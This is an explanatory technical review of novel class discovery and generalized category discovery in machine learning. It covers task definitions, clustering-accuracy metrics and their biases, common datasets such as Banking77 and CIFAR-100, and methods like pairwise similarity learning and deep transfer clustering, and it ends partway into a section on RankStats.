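# Discovering unseen classes in unlabeled data with knowledge from labeled classes

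## The problem, its parts and how results are scored

Novel class discovery is a machine-learning task in which a system groups unlabeled examples of new classes, using what it learned from labeled examples of other classes. The system does not name the groups, so a person has to look at each one and name it. Researchers have studied the task mostly on images and customer queries. For images, the version in which the unlabeled data mixes known and new classes is called generalized category discovery. The task is usually called out-of-domain intent discovery when the data are customer queries.

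Suppose a bank with a chatbot has thousands of customer queries that staff have labeled by intent (what the customer wants done), including reporting a lost card. It also has a log of queries that fit none of the defined intents. Some customers in the log ask why a top-up failed. Others say a top-up went through and then the money disappeared. A third group have found a card they thought was lost and want to know if it still works. These are all real intents in Banking77, a dataset of customer service queries introduced in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020). The bank wants to sort the log into these three groups before anyone reads it. The third group is hard to tell apart from an intent the bank already has, because its queries also contain the words "lost card". As Casanueva and colleagues point out, the meaning of single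 words does not always determine the intent.

### The task stated formally

The labeled set L holds N pairs (x, y) of an input and its class, and the unlabeled set U holds M inputs without classes. The classes in L come from a known set, Y_L. The true classes of the inputs in U come from a set Y_U and are hidden from the system. *Novel Class Discovery* (Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal as using both L and U to split U into as many groups as it has classes, so that the groups match those classes. Y_L and Y_U have no class in common in the pure setting, but they overlap in the mixed setting, where U holds inputs from both known and new classes.

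Nobody can score a system on classes that are truly unknown, so experimenters take a fully labeled dataset, hide the labels of some classes, and treat those classes as new. With MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 0 to 4 usually serve as the known classes and 5 to 9 as the new ones. Most methods are also given the number of new classes in advance, which would not be known in practice.

The formal statement leaves out an assumption, made explicit in *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025), that known and new classes should be similar in kind. Labeled animals can help a system separate other animals, but there is much less reason to expect labeled cars to help.

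### Neighboring tasks

Out-of-distribution detection flags unfamiliar inputs so that the system can refuse them or hand them to a person, but it doesn't sort them into new classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and should reject it instead of picking a dish. In the bank example, a perfect detector would give the failed top-ups, the vanished money and the found cards the same label, "unknown".

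Detecting that an input belongs to no known class is already hard. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, tested a range of classifiers on queries that users might reasonably send but that the system did not support. The best classifier got at least 96% of the supported queries right. The best result on unsupported queries was 66% caught, which required extra training examples of such queries. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, treat detection and discovery as successive stages in which a system rejects unknown inputs, groups them into classes, and then learns those classes without forgetting the old ones.

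Plain clustering groups data without labeled classes to indicate what kind of groups the user wants. Troisemaine and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that sorts pictures of birds, flowers and fish by dominant color. The clusters are statistically sound but useless to someone looking for fish. This may not matter on easy data, and many clustering methods exceed 90% accuracy on MNIST without labels.

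Semi-supervised learning also combines labeled and unlabeled data, but assumes that both contain the same classes. A variant called semi-supervised clustering accepts constraints on whether two examples belong together. The bank can derive such constraints for pairs of labeled queries, and in the pure setting it also knows that no labeled query belongs with an unlabeled one. But it has no constraints for pairs of unlabeled queries, which are the pairs it needs to decide.

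Zero-shot learning recognizes classes without labeled examples, but someone has to describe those classes first. If the bank could write the description "the customer's top-up failed", it would already have discovered that intent.

### Which kind of unfamiliar

"Out-of-distribution" covers both semantic shift, where new classes appear, and domain shift, where the classes stay the same but the style, source or recording conditions change. Much of the literature calls domain shift "covariate shift". *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. In its examples, a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system with no bicycle category, and familiar objects at night are a domain shift. For text, Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, contrast a flight-booking assistant that receives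 a request for meal vouchers (semantic shift) with a film-review classifier that receives book reviews (domain shift).

A detector that works well for one kind of shift can do little better than chance on the other. Arora and colleagues compared a detector based on a classifier's confidence in its answer with one based on a language model's estimate of how probable the text was. They scored both by AUROC, the percentage chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar text as stranger than a random familiar one, so 50 is chance level. On news stories from unseen topics, the confidence detector scored 78.9 and the language model 60.2. When the familiar texts were film reviews and the unfamiliar ones were reviews of businesses, the confidence detector scored 57.5 and the language model 98.7.

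In standard class discovery, the shift is semantic, meaning that the new classes come from the same source as the known ones but differ in what they are. The term "out-of-domain intent" is therefore misleading, since the hidden intents in Banking77 are as much about banking as the labeled ones. *COOkeD* (2025) calls a purely semantic shift "near" out-of-distribution and one combined with a large domain shift "far". The near kind is harder to detect by eye. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the features of a supervised classifier are often the wrong tool for finding new classes. This argument concerns detection, but it may also apply to discovery, since many discovery methods start from such features.

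### From a query to a cluster

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called the input's embedding. Methods almost always start from a pre-trained encoder, called the backbone. For text, the backbone is usually BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. For images, it is usually a ResNet or a vision transformer. If training goes well, messages from two customers who describe the same problem in different words have embeddings that are close together.

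The standard way to fit the encoder to the known classes is cross-entropy training. An extra output layer gives each known class a probability, and the loss for one example is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. The developer then discards the output layer and uses the last hidden layer as the embedding, hoping that features which separate the known classes will also separate new ones.

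The bet pays off to a fair degree. Mou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Watch the Neighbors*, hid a fifth of the Banking intents and ran the same clustering method with and without prior training on the labeled ones. Accuracy was 33% without it and 68% with cross-entropy training. (Contrastive losses, which pull chosen pairs of embeddings together and push others apart, can raise the figure further.)

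Next comes the grouping, and the simplest tool for it is k-means. The user picks a number K. The algorithm places K centers among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest center, moves each center to the mean of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle. Each round lowers, or at least does not raise, the sum of squared distances

SSE = Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − c(i)‖²,

where zᵢ is the embedding of example i and c(i) is the center of its cluster. The result depends on where the centers started. Fränti (2026), in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, notes that finding the guaranteed minimum is computationally intractable in general, but that good algorithms come close enough in practice, and repeated runs of k-means often do as well when clusters overlap. A more stubborn limitation is the shape of the clusters. K-means works best on round, compact ones,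 and nothing forces the complaints about vanished money to form a ball.

Many methods treat the result of clustering as pseudo-labels, which are labels that the system assigns to unlabeled examples and then trains on. The bank's system might run k-means, use each query's cluster as its class, train the encoder on those classes, and cluster again. Other methods assign pseudo-labels to pairs. They compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and mark the pair as "same class" if the similarity is above a threshold. Troisemaine and colleagues report thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95 in two well-known image methods, both set arbitrarily. If queries about found cards start out in the wrong cluster, further training can keep them there.

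### Scoring a grouping

A cluster has a number and no name, so a score has to begin by deciding which cluster stands for which class. Clustering accuracy (ACC) picks the one-to-one pairing that makes the system look best and then counts the examples in the right place:

ACC = max over p of (1/M) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = p(ŷᵢ)].

Here ŷᵢ is the cluster of example i, yᵢ is its true class, p is a one-to-one pairing of clusters with classes, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With 23 hidden intents, there are about 2.6 × 10²² possible pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, in time that grows with the cube of the number of clusters.

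Suppose the bank's log has ten queries and the system returns three clusters.

| | Failed top-up | Vanished money | Found card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Pairing the clusters with the classes in the order shown assigns 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 queries correctly, so ACC is 0.8. The next best pairing assigns only 5 correctly.

Without the one-to-one rule, several clusters could stand for the same class, and a system that put every query in its own cluster would score 100%. When the numbers of clusters and classes differ, the scorer adds empty dummy clusters or classes to make them equal, and every query in an unmatched cluster counts as wrong. This can be harsh on a system that splits failed top-ups by cause, which would lose points for a distinction the bank might have liked. Which grouping should count as correct is a separate question.

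Two other measures need no pairing. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a query's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. It divides the mutual information of the two labelings by the geometric mean of their entropies, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the example, it is 0.61.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the clusters and the classes agree on which pairs of examples belong together. Ten queries form 45 pairs. The clusters and the classes agree on 35 of them, 8 that belong together and 27 that belong apart, which gives a plain Rand index of 0.78. Most pairs belong apart, so even a random grouping gets many of them right. ARI subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest, so that 0 means random grouping and 1 means perfect. The example's ARI is 0.46. The same ten queries score 0.80 on ACC, 0.61 on NMI and 0.46 on ARI, so it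 is pointless to compare an ACC from one paper with an NMI from another.

Which method ranks higher can also depend on the measure. Mou and colleagues tested two earlier methods, DKT and DeepAligned, with a fifth of the Banking intents hidden. DKT scored higher on ACC (69.6 to 67.0), but DeepAligned scored higher on ARI (58.8 to 57.0) and NMI (76.1 to 73.2). Mou and colleagues regard ACC as the most important of the three, and most of the field seems to agree.

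Each measure has its own bias. Fränti shows a k-means result with 18 of 100 clusters in the wrong place and an NMI of 0.96, so a high NMI on a dataset with many classes deserves some suspicion. Large clusters dominate ARI. They also dominate ACC, because it counts every example equally, so a bank could see a high ACC from a model that misses a rare intent the bank cares about. Reporting all three measures takes little effort and reduces the risk of being misled by the bias of any one. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026), a paper on generative models, includes NMI and ARI as a check on ACC that involves no matching.

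The matching step causes a more serious problem in the mixed setting. Many recent methods use a classifier with one output per class, and training on labels ties some of those outputs to known classes. The usual scoring method discards these ties and uses the Hungarian algorithm to re-pair all outputs with classes. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one known and one new class. When each output is paired with its intended class, 7 + 5 = 12 predictions are correct. Swapping the pairs makes 46 + 44 = 90 predictions count as correct, so the algorithm swaps them, and a system that confuses the two classes almost completely gets a high score.

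Wang and colleagues then rescored seven configurations of existing methods, fixing the known outputs and matching only the new ones. The results barely changed on coarse image datasets. On Herbarium 19, a collection of 683 plant classes, one configuration's new-class accuracy fell from 38.3% to 12.6%, moving it from second to last of the seven. On bird species, no configuration dropped by more than 2 points. Old leaderboards for the mixed setting are therefore still useful, but the fine-grained ones need to be reread with this problem in mind. The pure setting doesn't have this problem because it has no known classes to swap.

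According to He and colleagues, most methods are scored by ACC on the same unlabeled examples they were trained on, and only some are also scored on a separate test set. Scoring on the training examples is the right test for a bank with a backlog of queries to sort, but it is a weaker guide to how well the method will sort next month's queries.

### The datasets that recur

Most results in this field come from three collections of queries and a handful of image sets. The text experiments use Banking77 (usually shortened to Banking), CLINC, from Larson and colleagues, and HWU64. Liu, Eshghi and colleagues (2019) collected HWU64 to compare commercial language tools in *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents*. The image counts below combine the labeled and unlabeled parts of the usual mixed-setting benchmark.

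| Dataset | Content | Classes | Examples | Usual share of new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | queries, one domain | 77 | 13,083 | 10%, 20% or 30% |
| CLINC | queries, 10 domains | 150 | 22,500 | 30% |
| HWU64 | queries, 21 domains | 64 | 25,716 | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 100 | 50,000 | 20% |
| ImageNet-100 | photographs | 100 | about 127,000 | 50% |
| ImageNet-1K | photographs | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50% |
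| CUB | bird species | 200 | about 6,000 | 50% |
| Stanford Cars | car models | 196 | about 8,100 | 50% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | aircraft types | 100 | about 6,700 | 50% |

For the mixed setting, experimenters usually keep the labels on half the images of each known class and move the other half into the unlabeled set. In CIFAR-100 that leaves 20,000 labeled images of 80 classes and 30,000 unlabeled images of all 100.

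A dataset's difficulty depends more on how finely its classes divide the subject than on its size. CUB, Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft each cover one kind of object, and CUB has only about 30 pictures per species. Among text datasets, Banking is similarly fine-grained, and some of its intents partly overlap, such as a failed top-up and a reversed top-up. With 30% of the intents hidden, DKT reached an ACC of 95.0% on CLINC and 66.5% on Banking.

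## Unlabeled data with only new classes, or with known and new classes mixed

The bank can collect only the queries that its chatbot could not classify, hoping that they all express new intents, or it can collect a month of raw traffic, in which a few questions about found cards are mixed with many reports of lost ones. Researchers treat these as separate tasks, and a method that does well on one kind of data can do badly on the other.

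### The two settings

In the pure setting, the labeled and unlabeled data share no classes (Y_L ∩ Y_U = ∅). *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines the mixed setting by Y_L ⊂ Y_U, so every known class also appears in the unlabeled data. In the mixed setting, He and colleagues require only that the two sets overlap, so some known classes may be missing from the unlabeled data. They consider open-world semi-supervised learning, which Cao, Brbić and Leskovec proposed at about the same time, to be the same task under another name.

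When the unlabeled data contain only new classes, the system can rule out every known class for every unlabeled example. RankStats, an image method from 2020, trains one output layer on the labeled images and another on the unlabeled ones, and never has to choose which layer to use for an image. When the unlabeled data are mixed, each example may belong to a known class or a new one. For example, if half the photographs of dogs are labeled and the other half are unlabeled and mixed with photographs of coyotes, the system has to recognize the dogs as well as group the coyotes.

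For text, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Label Enhanced Prototypical Contrastive Learning for Uniformed Intent Discovery*, call the setting with only new classes the "OOD-setting" and the mixed one the "open-setting". They classify CDAC+ and DeepAligned, two methods for customer queries, as methods for mixed data, and DKT as one for data with only new classes. But in *Watch the Neighbors*, Mou and colleagues ran all three on data with only new classes. A reported accuracy for DeepAligned on Banking can therefore come from either setting, and accuracies from different settings are not comparable.

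A third task combines pure unlabeled data with a goal closer to that of the mixed setting.

| Task | Classes in the unlabeled data | What the system must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Pure setting | new only | groups of new-class examples |
| Mixed setting | known and new | a known class or a new group for every unlabeled example |
| Generalized intent discovery | new only | one classifier for known and new classes |

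### Generalized intent discovery

After the bank has sorted its log, it still needs a chatbot that handles both old and new intents. *Generalized Intent Discovery* (Mou, He and colleagues, 2022) addresses this task. The system receives labeled queries from N known intents and unlabeled queries from M new ones, and must assign any incoming query to one of the N + M classes.

Their pipeline version first trains a BERT encoder on the labeled queries, then clusters the unlabeled ones with k-means or DeepAligned and uses the clusters as pseudo-labels. It then trains a classifier with N + M outputs on all the data, using cross-entropy. The target for a labeled query is its true class followed by M zeros, and for an unlabeled query it is N zeros followed by the pseudo-label. The weakness is that the classifier is trained on any clustering mistakes as if they were correct labels.

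The end-to-end version clusters and classifies at the same time. It has one output layer for the known intents and one for the new ones, and joins their outputs into a single prediction. For each unlabeled query it makes two slightly different versions, x₁ and x₂, by randomly switching off parts of the network. Each version yields a pseudo-label, and training uses it as the target for the other:

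ℓ(x₁, ŷ₂) + ℓ(x₂, ŷ₁),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. This loss has a trivial solution, which is to put every query in the same cluster so that the two versions always agree. To block it, the method picks the pseudo-labels for a whole batch at once. If L holds the network's outputs for the batch and Ŷ the pseudo-labels, it maximizes

Tr(ŶL) + εH(Ŷ)

under the condition that each of the M clusters receives an equal share of the batch. The first term rewards agreement with the network's own predictions. The entropy H favors softer assignments, and ε is a small weight, here 0.05. The equal shares are a strong assumption, since real customers do not raise every new problem equally often.

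With 40% of the Banking intents hidden, the end-to-end version classified 72.3% of new-intent queries correctly, compared with 69.1% for the pipeline with DeepAligned and 62.3% for the pipeline with k-means. The end-to-end version was also slightly more accurate on known intents (92.8%, against 91.7% for the DeepAligned pipeline), and training took about 26 minutes instead of 74.

Joint training alone is not enough, though. Mou and colleagues also tested a variant of DeepAligned that clusters labeled and unlabeled queries together, and it scored only 55.0% on new intents and 82.3% on known ones. They suspect that clustering assigns wrong pseudo-labels to some of the known queries, so the end-to-end version may do better partly because it keeps the true labels.

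### The case for each setting

In *Watch the Neighbors*, Mou and colleagues use only new classes in the unlabeled data because, they say, mixing in known classes makes it hard to evaluate the discovery of new intents fairly. This assumes that the experiment should measure how well a system forms new classes. A score on mixed data also depends on how well the system recognizes known classes, so a higher score need not mean better discovery.

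This is clearly right about overall accuracy. In the mixed version of CIFAR-100, 20,000 of the 30,000 unlabeled images belong to known classes, so a method can rank higher just by recognizing those classes better. Reporting accuracy on new classes separately helps, but it does not fully isolate discovery. If a system mistakes a coyote (a new class) for a dog (a known class), its new-class accuracy falls even if it separates coyotes from every other new animal perfectly.

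Vaze and colleagues argue for mixed data because they consider the assumption that all unlabeled images are new "usually unrealistic". They mention supermarket products, medical images and road vehicles, but botany is perhaps their best example. Botanists know of roughly 400,000 plant species and estimate that about 80,000 remain undiscovered, so a cabinet of unsorted specimens will probably hold both known and new species. Finding the new ones is a large part of the work, and a method that accepts only new classes requires someone to do it first. Open-world semi-supervised learning also drops the assumption that all unlabeled data is new.

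The two arguments are compatible because one concerns what an experiment should isolate and the other what a deployed system will face. The mixed benchmarks are not especially realistic either. The usual splits of CIFAR-10, ImageNet-100 and CUB leave about two new-class images for every known-class image in the unlabeled data. A bank's raw traffic presumably contains far more messages with known intents than with new ones.

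The pure setting is also easier to justify for customer queries than for photographs. A chatbot already rejects queries when its confidence is low, and Mou and colleagues assume that the unlabeled data in generalized intent discovery come from these rejected queries. Whether the data contain only new classes depends on how accurately the chatbot separates new intents from known ones.

### Filtering the data first

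In *One Stone, Four Birds*, Wang and Mine (2024) built a complete system of this kind, in which an out-of-distribution detector selects the queries to cluster. They trained an encoder on the known intents and computed the center of each intent's embeddings. The detector measures each query's distance from the nearest center and flags the query if that distance exceeds a threshold. K-means then groups the flagged queries into new intents.

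The threshold is set to catch 90% of the new-intent queries in a validation set. When the detector catches 90% of the new-intent queries in the test data, it also flags as new 15.7% of the known-intent queries on Banking, 8.5% on CLINC and 4.3% on SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant commands with seven intents.

These error rates look tolerable, but their effect depends on how common known queries are. Suppose a share π of all queries express new intents, and the detector flags a fraction t of those and a fraction f of the known ones. Known queries then make up

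f(1 − π) / (f(1 − π) + tπ)

of the flagged data. Wang and Mine hid 20 of the 77 Banking intents, and the test set has 40 queries per intent, so 800 queries are new and 2,280 are known. The detector would flag about 720 of the new queries and 358 of the known ones, which means that a third of the supposedly pure data is known. The same calculation gives about 22% for CLINC. If only a tenth of a bank's traffic expressed new intents, the Banking error rates would make the flagged data 61% known.

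K-means cannot reject a query, so it has to assign those 358 queries to clusters. They may join a cluster of similar new queries or form a cluster of their own. If they form their own, two new intents may have to share a cluster, because the number of clusters is fixed.

The 80 new queries that the detector missed never reach the clustering, and the chatbot assigns them to known intents. These misses are unlikely to be random. For example, the detector could miss most of the queries about found cards because they resemble queries about lost cards, leaving too few to form a visible group.

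Mou and colleagues tested contamination in generalized intent discovery by adding queries with known intents to the unlabeled data. Every method became worse at both classifying known intents and clustering new ones. At 15% contamination, the end-to-end version clustered new intents less accurately than the DeepAligned pipeline, which it had beaten on clean data. They argue that the end-to-end version relies more on knowledge of the known intents, so it is harmed more when known queries receive new-intent pseudo-labels. The contamination estimated above for Banking is about twice this 15% level.

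Wang and Mine report a clustering accuracy of 81.2% for the new Banking intents, but do not show how much the detector's mistakes lower that figure. Their threshold also depends on a validation set in which someone has marked the new-intent queries as new. A bank that has not yet discovered those intents has no such set, so it would have to choose a threshold without knowing what share of the new-intent queries it would catch.

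### Scoring known and new classes together

A test that covers both known and new classes can be task-aware or task-agnostic. In a task-aware test, the system is told whether each example belongs to a known or a new class and chooses only among the classes in that group. In a task-agnostic test, it must choose among all the classes. Task-aware scores can be much higher because the system cannot confuse a known class with a new one.

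Scoring can leak the same information when it matches clusters to classes. Suppose a system puts 100 dogs, a known class, and 100 coyotes, a new class, into one cluster. If the scorer matches known and new examples separately, it matches the cluster to "dog" when scoring the dogs and to "coyote" when scoring the coyotes. Both groups score 100%, although the system did not separate them. Joint matching assigns the cluster to only one class, so the overall score is 50%.

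Vaze and colleagues therefore match clusters to all classes at once, then compute separate accuracies for known and new classes. On CIFAR-100, a version of k-means that keeps labeled images in their correct clusters raised new-class accuracy from 56.6% to 66.5% but, oddly, lowered known-class accuracy from 78.3% to 76.2%. They suspect that the matching assigned some clean clusters to new classes because that raised overall accuracy. When they matched known and new classes separately, both accuracies went up.

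As the previous section described, joint matching can also re-pair classifier outputs that already stand for known classes. If the example had one more coyote and the classifier labeled all 201 animals "dog", the best one-to-one matching would pair the "dog" output with coyotes, because there would be 101 coyotes and only 100 dogs. The classifier would then score 100% on new classes even though it never predicted a new class.

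Wang and colleagues, who described this flaw in October 2026, call it semantic mismapping. They also worked out when it occurs. Take a loop of classes y₁, …, y_k that includes at least one known class, and let ŷᵢ be the output that properly belongs to yᵢ. Moving each output one step along the loop changes the number of correct predictions, and the loss is

m = Σᵢ [C(yᵢ → ŷᵢ) − C(yᵢ₊₁ → ŷᵢ)],

where C(y → ŷ) counts the examples of class y that received output ŷ, and y_k₊₁ is y₁. Joint matching overrides the proper meanings whenever some loop has a negative m. For the dogs and coyotes, m = (100 − 101) + (0 − 0) = −1.

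They propose Semantics-Preserving Evaluation (SPE), the rescoring described earlier, which fixes the known outputs and matches only the new ones. Under SPE, the classifier in the example would score 100% on dogs and 0% on coyotes, because assigning a new-class example to a known class, or the reverse, is always an error. For clustering methods without named outputs, SPE first uses the labeled examples to decide which cluster stands for each known class.

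On Herbarium 19, every configuration lost at least 17 points of new-class accuracy, and the drop already mentioned was the largest. Under SPE, a method called ProtoGCD rose from sixth place to first among the seven configurations, and GET fell from first to fourth. For the configuration with the largest gap, joint matching had reassigned 119 of the 341 known outputs to new classes and so counted 3,076 extra images as correct, out of about 25,000.

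Joint matching also overstated new-class accuracy on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet-1K, by about 7 points in both configurations tested, although scores barely changed on the smaller coarse datasets. The clustering method that Wang and colleagues tested had smaller gaps, at most 2.75 points on new classes.

SPE seems the better measure for a chatbot that acts on its own predictions, because later relabeling doesn't help a customer who was given the lost-card procedure by mistake. Joint matching is more defensible if staff inspect and name every group afterwards. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting both. Mou and colleagues had already done something similar for queries in 2022, when they matched only the new outputs to score generalized intent discovery.

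### Pure-setting methods on mixed data

UNO, a 2021 image method by Enrico Fini and colleagues, trains on swapped pseudo-labels. It scored 93.3% on the new classes of CIFAR-10 when the unlabeled data contained only new classes. To run it on mixed data, Vaze and colleagues joined its separate output layers for known and new classes, so that an unlabeled image could receive a pseudo-label from either group. This version, UNO+, scored 98.3% on known classes but 53.8% on new ones.

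Those two experiments differed in model and protocol as well as in mixing. Work in the pure setting usually trains a small ResNet from scratch, whereas Vaze and colleagues started from a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, using the DINO method. They also matched all ten classes jointly and chose when to stop training based on accuracy on a validation set of only known classes, which may have favored those classes.

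The backbone is unlikely to be the cause, because plain k-means on its embeddings did far better on the new classes of CIFAR-10 without any further training. The table gives accuracy in percent for k-means, UNO+ and a similar adaptation of RankStats, all on the same backbone.

| | CIFAR-10 known | CIFAR-10 new | CIFAR-100 known | CIFAR-100 new | Stanford Cars known | Stanford Cars new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
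| K-means | 85.7 | 82.5 | 52.2 | 50.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 |
| RankStats+ | 19.2 | 60.5 | 77.6 | 19.3 | 61.8 | 12.1 |
| UNO+ | 98.3 | 53.8 | 80.6 | 47.2 | 70.5 | 18.6 |

Vaze and colleagues blame the output layers, which start untrained and overfit to the labeled classes. They also found that with longer training, accuracy on new classes began to rise while accuracy on known classes fell. Overfitting is consistent with most of the table, but it does not obviously explain why RankStats+ did worse on known classes than on new ones on CIFAR-10. On Stanford Cars, where the pre-trained embeddings barely separate the car models, UNO+ beat k-means even on new classes.

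## How labeled classes guide the clustering of new ones

When the unlabeled data contain only new classes, RankStats and UNO do much better than k-means. With half the classes of CIFAR-100 treated as new, k-means groups 28.3% of the new images correctly, an improved RankStats 44.1%, and UNO more than 50%. None of the labels belong to the new classes, so anything learned from the labels must be general enough to apply to other classes.

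Troisemaine and colleagues sort the methods by when they use the labels. Two-stage methods learn something from the labeled data and then apply it to the unlabeled data, while one-stage methods train on both together.

### A learned judgment of same or different

The label "lost card" doesn't help classify a query about a top-up, but we can still ask whether any two queries have the same intent. Hsu, Lv and Kira (2017) based a method for images on this observation in *Learning to cluster in order to transfer across domains and tasks*.

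One experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. A network takes two drawings and predicts whether they show the same character. It is trained on 964 characters from 30 alphabets, using the class labels to determine which pairs match. The network then compares drawings from an alphabet outside its training data, and its predictions, rounded to "same" or "different", become pseudo-labels for the pairs.

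Another network does the clustering. It has one output per cluster and turns each drawing into a probability distribution over the clusters. Let P and Q be the distributions for two drawings. If the pseudo-label is "same", the loss is

D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P),

and if it is "different", the loss is

max(0, σ − D(P‖Q)) + max(0, σ − D(Q‖P)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c/q_c), is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Training reduces the divergence between the two distributions in a "same" pair and, for a "different" pair, increases it until it reaches σ, which Hsu and colleagues set to 2.

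Over 20 unseen alphabets, the method averaged 82.4% accuracy, compared with 21.7% for k-means on the images themselves. MPCK-means, an older version of k-means that accepts constraints on pairs, reached 81.9% with the same pair predictions. So nearly all of the gain came from these predictions rather than the network that turned them into clusters.

Those predictions were noisy. Across all the unseen characters, the comparison network correctly labeled 92.7% of the matching pairs and 99.5% of the others, but only 39.2% of the pairs it labeled "same" really matched. Non-matching pairs are so much more common that even a 0.5% error rate produces many false matches. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the errors partly cancel out in training, because a batch of 100 drawings yields 10,000 pairs and the correct predictions mostly favor the same cluster for a given drawing.

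Their KL loss has another weakness. Two drawings with completely undecided distributions, such as 50% for each of two clusters, have a divergence of 0, so a "same" pair is already perfect without either drawing being in a cluster. Hsu, Lv and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-class Classification without Multi-class Labels*, replaced the loss with one that follows from probability. If f(xᵢ) is the distribution for example i, the probability that two examples share a class is

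ŝᵢⱼ = f(xᵢ)ᵀf(xⱼ),

the sum over clusters of the chance that both are in that cluster. The loss is then ordinary binary cross-entropy between this number and the pair label sᵢⱼ, which is 1 for "same" and 0 for "different":

L = −Σᵢⱼ [sᵢⱼ log ŝᵢⱼ + (1 − sᵢⱼ) log(1 − ŝᵢⱼ)].

With distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), ŝ is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The loss is 0.30 if the label is "same" and 1.35 if it is "different". Two examples with distributions (0.5, 0.5) get ŝ = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 under either label, so the network can bring the loss near zero only by assigning examples to clusters with high confidence. The derivation is approximate because it treats the pair labels as independent of each other given the inputs, although if A matches B and B matches C, then A has to match C.

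With correct pair labels, the new loss works about as well as full class labels. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with it had an error rate of 6.6%, compared with 6.7% for class labels and 73.8% for the older KL loss. (On a shallower network, all three reached 10.2%.)

When the pair labels were predicted, however, the better loss could not make up for wrong pair labels. Han, Rebuffi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Discovering and Learning New Visual Categories with Ranking Statistics*, tested both methods on CIFAR-100 with 20 new classes. The older loss scored 14.3% and the newer one 21.3%, while k-means on features learned from the labeled images scored 56.6%.

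The first assumption to fail in this approach is that the pair predictions are accurate enough. With 20 equally large classes, only about 5% of pairs match. If the comparison network wrongly matches 5% of the rest, it produces about as many false matches as there are true ones. The network also had only 80 labeled classes to learn from here, compared with 964 on Omniglot. Hsu and colleagues had described having few labeled classes as a harder case that they had not explored. *Multi-Class Classification from Noisy-Similarity-Labeled Data* (2020) makes the more general point that classifiers get worse when a method designed for clean pair labels receives noisy ones.

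### A transferred embedding with sharpened clusters

In *Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering*, Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2019) transfer only the embedding from the labeled classes, then improve the clusters and the embedding together, without predicting pairs.

After training an encoder on the known classes, they embed the unlabeled images, reduce the embedding to K dimensions, where K is the number of new classes, and run k-means to get K starting centers. Each image then gets a soft assignment,

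p(k|i) ∝ (1 + ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖²/α)^(−(α+1)/2),

where zᵢ is the embedding of image i, μₖ is the center of cluster k and α sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Simply minimizing the k-means objective at this point would collapse the embeddings onto the nearest centers, so the method moves more gradually. It computes a slightly more confident target,

q(k|i) ∝ p(k|i)² / Σⱼ p(k|j),

and trains the encoder and the centers to reduce the KL divergence from p to q. After a warm-up of ten passes through the data, it recomputes the targets after every pass.

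Squaring makes the assignments sharper. An image with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 gets targets of 0.69 and 0.31 if the two clusters are equally large. The denominator lowers the targets for large clusters. For the same image, the targets are 0.53 and 0.47 if the first cluster is twice as large as the second, and 0.43 and 0.57 if it is three times as large.

On ImageNet with 30 new classes, k-means on the transferred features reached 71.9% accuracy, the two methods from Hsu's group 73.8% and 74.4%, and deep transfer clustering 78.3%. On CIFAR-10 with five new classes, k-means reached 65.5% and deep transfer clustering 74.9%. Adding a penalty for giving an image and an altered copy of it different cluster assignments raised deep transfer clustering's accuracy to 87.5%.

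However, the labels matter only at the start, when the encoder learns the known classes. After that, the loss uses only the unlabeled images and the method's own cluster assignments. The method therefore assumes that the starting clusters are mostly right, and this is the first assumption to fail. Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman give examples of horses grouped with dogs because their heads had a similar pose and color, and of trucks by the sea grouped with ships. If a horse starts with a probability of 0.6 for the dog cluster, its next target will probably be higher, and the method has no outside evidence to correct the mistake.

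The results depend heavily on the starting point. K-means scored only 42.6% on five new digits from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and the full method reached 60.9%. An encoder trained on ImageNet worked reasonably well as a starting point for all ten CIFAR-10 classes (78.9%), but not for house numbers, which have little in common with ImageNet's photographs.

### Pairs that share their strongest features

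RankStats, from Han, Rebuffi and colleagues, returns to comparing pairs of images, but without the separate comparison network. It also trains on the labeled images until the end, which makes it a one-stage method.

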